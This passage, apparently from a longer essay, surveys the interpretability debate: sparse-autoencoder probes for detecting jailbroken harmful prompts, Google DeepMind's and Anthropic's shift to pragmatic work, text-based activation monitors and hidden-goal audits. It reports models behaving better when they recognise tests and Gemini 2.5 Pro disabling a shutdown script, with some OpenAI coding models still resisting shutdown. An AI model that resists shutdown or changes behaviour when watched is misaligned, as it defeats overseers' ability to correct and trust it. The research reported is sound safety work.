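Sharkey thought one set of results in particular had brought on the crisis. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task unrelated to interpretability. They reasoned that a detector built from a few meaningful features should not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation.

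The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones contained a harmful request but asked only for something like a word count. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

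Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
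| One autoencoder feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the feature detectors and the linear probe. After that training, the probe on the reconstruction still lost 0.039 on unfamiliar prompts.

The reconstruction result is especially informative because it compares the same kind of detector on the original activations and on the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The information the autoencoder left out made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but the difference was about 25 times as large on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction error was harmless.

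The prediction was clearly wrong, but any of several assumptions could be at fault. "Harmful intent" may be a blend of many concepts rather than a simple combination of a few. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant features, or learned accidental patterns as well as it learned the real ones. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. The result is therefore stronger evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool than against the existence of features. The winning probe was a direction in activation space, which fits the idea that networks store properties as directions, although a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

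The autoencoders did also help expose a flaw in the data. One of their most useful features for separating the two original datasets responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. They fixed this before training the final detectors. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same accidental pattern and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

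Other researchers had similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoder probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of those methods didn't consistently improve performance. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative.

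Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority but to keep using autoencoders for exploration. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

### The pragmatic turn

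On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence safe, then picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that tracks progress on that problem. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

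The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted that direction while the model ran, and saw the rate rise to about 8%. They did this with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such a direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause bad behaviour rather than reveal it, but doubts that this happened here.

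In another case the team didn't need the model's internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Their explanation passed a test it could have failed, although it named no components. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.)

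The team gives several reasons for the change. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and lists obstacles such as self-repair, reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing, and models that now act over many steps and use tools. Recent models also give it more to study, such as deception and awareness of being tested, which earlier models barely showed. Finally, it wants results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five.

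These reasons reflect the team's view of networks. The team suspects that they contain some clear structure, which drives the most important behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It is willing to leave the tail unexplained. In the terms of the previous section, it gives up Coverage, at least for now, and keeps a modest form of Decomposition.

### The case for full understanding

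Defenders of ambitious mechanistic interpretability replied that same month. They compare a method that only changes behaviour to fixing software by flipping settings until it works, because in both cases nobody knows when the fix will stop working. They argue that understanding the mechanism should give at least some warning. It should also help most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is cooperating or only pretending to.

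They also dispute that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. One measure replaces a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written description and checks whether the model still performs well. Another applies causal scrubbing, or some successor, to a proposed circuit. They admit that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests.

Defenders don't treat the zero as a refutation, because it measures how far the field is from its goal. It would refute anyone who claimed to have fully explained a language model, but nobody claims that. Researchers can use weaker tests for now and replace them with stricter ones as their methods improve. Defenders think incentives are the bigger problem, because a circuit that passes a strict test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed a weak test, so researchers get little credit for the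 extra rigour.

This is reasonable, but a test that every method fails can't show which method is better. The defence makes the approach testable only if its defenders expect scores on the strict tests to rise eventually. Since then, Tigges and colleagues have partly succeeded in simulating neurons from their descriptions. This is close to the kind of test the defenders had in mind, though it didn't cover a whole model.

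The defence relies heavily on work on sparse circuits. Researchers trained new transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. In these models, a circuit for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity to IOI needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas the IOI circuit's 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. People could often understand the whole sparse circuit within a day.

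These circuits also passed a somewhat harder test than the IOI circuit did. They kept working when the replacement activations were averages over all of the training text, rather than only over sentences similar to those in the task. But mean ablation is a weaker test than full causal scrubbing, and neurons picked at random from the sparse models were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

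The main limitation is that the researchers built these models to be understandable. Their results show that a transformer can carry out simple tasks through small, readable circuits, but not that existing models do so. The defenders hope to connect sparse models to ordinary ones, or to build an interpretable model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-1 and learn from its structure. Either would be the kind of new result Lakatos asked for.

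Critics again object that capable models are too complex. They add that looking up details as needed doesn't entirely solve this, because an answer about one part may depend on hidden structure elsewhere. Defenders can settle for very reliable explanations, but their work then becomes hard to distinguish from pragmatic work.

Other objections to the pragmatic approach concern how science makes progress. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and that research aimed at a ten-year payoff may miss the most important ideas. The team agrees that this might be true and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones on practical tasks, only work that does well on those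 tasks survives, whether or not it produces any understanding.

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

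Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Claude and other systems have also been involved in serious incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team could explain Gemini's behaviour by reading its reasoning. If reading a model's reasoning becomes less reliable, even strict pragmatists will need methods for examining its internals.

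*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to turn activations into text. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

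The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The first model could write "the user likes purple" whenever the user is a doctor, and the second could learn to decode this and reconstruct the activation perfectly from a false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. Their descriptions did become more informative during training, but even a true description would only report what an activation contains, not explain how the model computed it. Adopting the method therefore changes the kind of explanation researchers get, as well as the tool they use.

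Anthropic still does basic research. Lindsey's team studies how models think and how they generalise from their training, at several levels of description besides individual components.

### Evidence, urgency or a change of goal

Google DeepMind's team says it would not return to full reverse-engineering if it expected to have more time. It would prefer research with quick feedback even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away. Short timelines strengthen its case for these changes but are not its only reason for them.

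The teams have also changed what they are trying to achieve. Google DeepMind's researchers always hoped to make AI safer, but they used to treat general understanding as the way to do it. They now say that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering. Dropping a goal because something else looks more useful doesn't show that the goal was impossible.

These decisions do provide some evidence, however. Both teams had good access to models, plenty of computing power and every reason to want the ambitious plan to succeed, and both report that it went worse than they had hoped. This makes it less likely that current methods can produce a complete and readable account of a leading model. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of features and circuits, since both teams still rely on directions in activation space. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had already called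 the field's record poor, would draw a stronger conclusion.

The two decisions also aren't independent. Google DeepMind's main example of useful work came from Lindsey's team, and Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post. The change was also gradual, since Nanda had already moved away from hoping for full reverse-engineering when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025.

By Lakatos's standard, work on small networks looks progressive, because exact explanations led to rival ones, new tests and sometimes proofs. The effort to improve autoencoders by reducing their reconstruction error looked close to degenerating by 2025, because the scores improved but most of the expected uses did not appear. Attempts to explain whole frontier models have produced too few firm predictions to be judged either way.

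### What would change each side's mind

Google DeepMind's researchers state fairly clearly what would persuade them. The table gives results that should count against each of the other positions.

| Position | Result that should change it |
|---|---|
| Prefer simple methods and practical tasks | A complex method, perhaps from ambitious research, that clearly does better on an important task (stated by the team) |
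| Give autoencoders a lower priority | Major progress on their known flaws, or an especially important and tractable new direction (stated by the team) |
| Aim for full understanding | Strict tests that stay at zero for years while scores on weaker tests rise |
| Divide up the weights | Methods that work on large models but still yield arbitrary or overlapping components |
| Rely on text descriptions of activations | Descriptions that often turn out to be false, or that miss problems which tracing mechanisms would catch |

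Defenders of full understanding have the most left to specify, because they need to say how many years "for years" means. They could name a model, a test and a date. For example, they could predict that within three years a description of a GPT-1-sized model will preserve half of the model's performance under full causal scrubbing. Missing the target would give funders a reason to spend less on full understanding, though it wouldn't prove that the goal is impossible.

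Pragmatists face a milder version of the same problem. They can switch tasks whenever a method fails, and a method can succeed on a task for reasons that won't carry over to future models. Google DeepMind's team warns of both risks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but fail when it mattered.

### Auditing and re-running studies

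Published successes alone are not enough to judge whether a research programme is progressing. Suppose 20 teams independently test the same false claim, and each has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one team gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only teams with positive results publish, the claim will look confirmed.

Several of the 2026 proposals described earlier would help with this. Registering predictions in advance, as Bugaud suggests, would put the failed ones on record too. The preset tolerances in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* would make it clear whether a replication had succeeded, and researchers could use Lin and Liu's lists of assumptions to decide what to vary when repeating a study. Other researchers want a method to count as successful only if it beats prompting and fine-tuning and still works with different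 settings and random seeds.

Re-running old studies used to take more time than most researchers could spare. AI agents have made it quicker, and Cammarata proposes using them to test explanations on a large scale. An agent could repeat a published circuit search with new prompts, other ablation methods and a randomised model, then report how often the original conclusion holds. But an agent could also try thousands of analyses until one gave the desired result, so these checks need fixed rules even more than human studies do.

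Audits can also test methods on models with a deliberately planted secret. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other teams to find it. Google DeepMind's team considers this a good test of understanding, but notes that the teams had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the work was clever text search. A stricter version would withhold the training data and include some models with no hidden goal, to measure how often a method reports a goal that isn't there.
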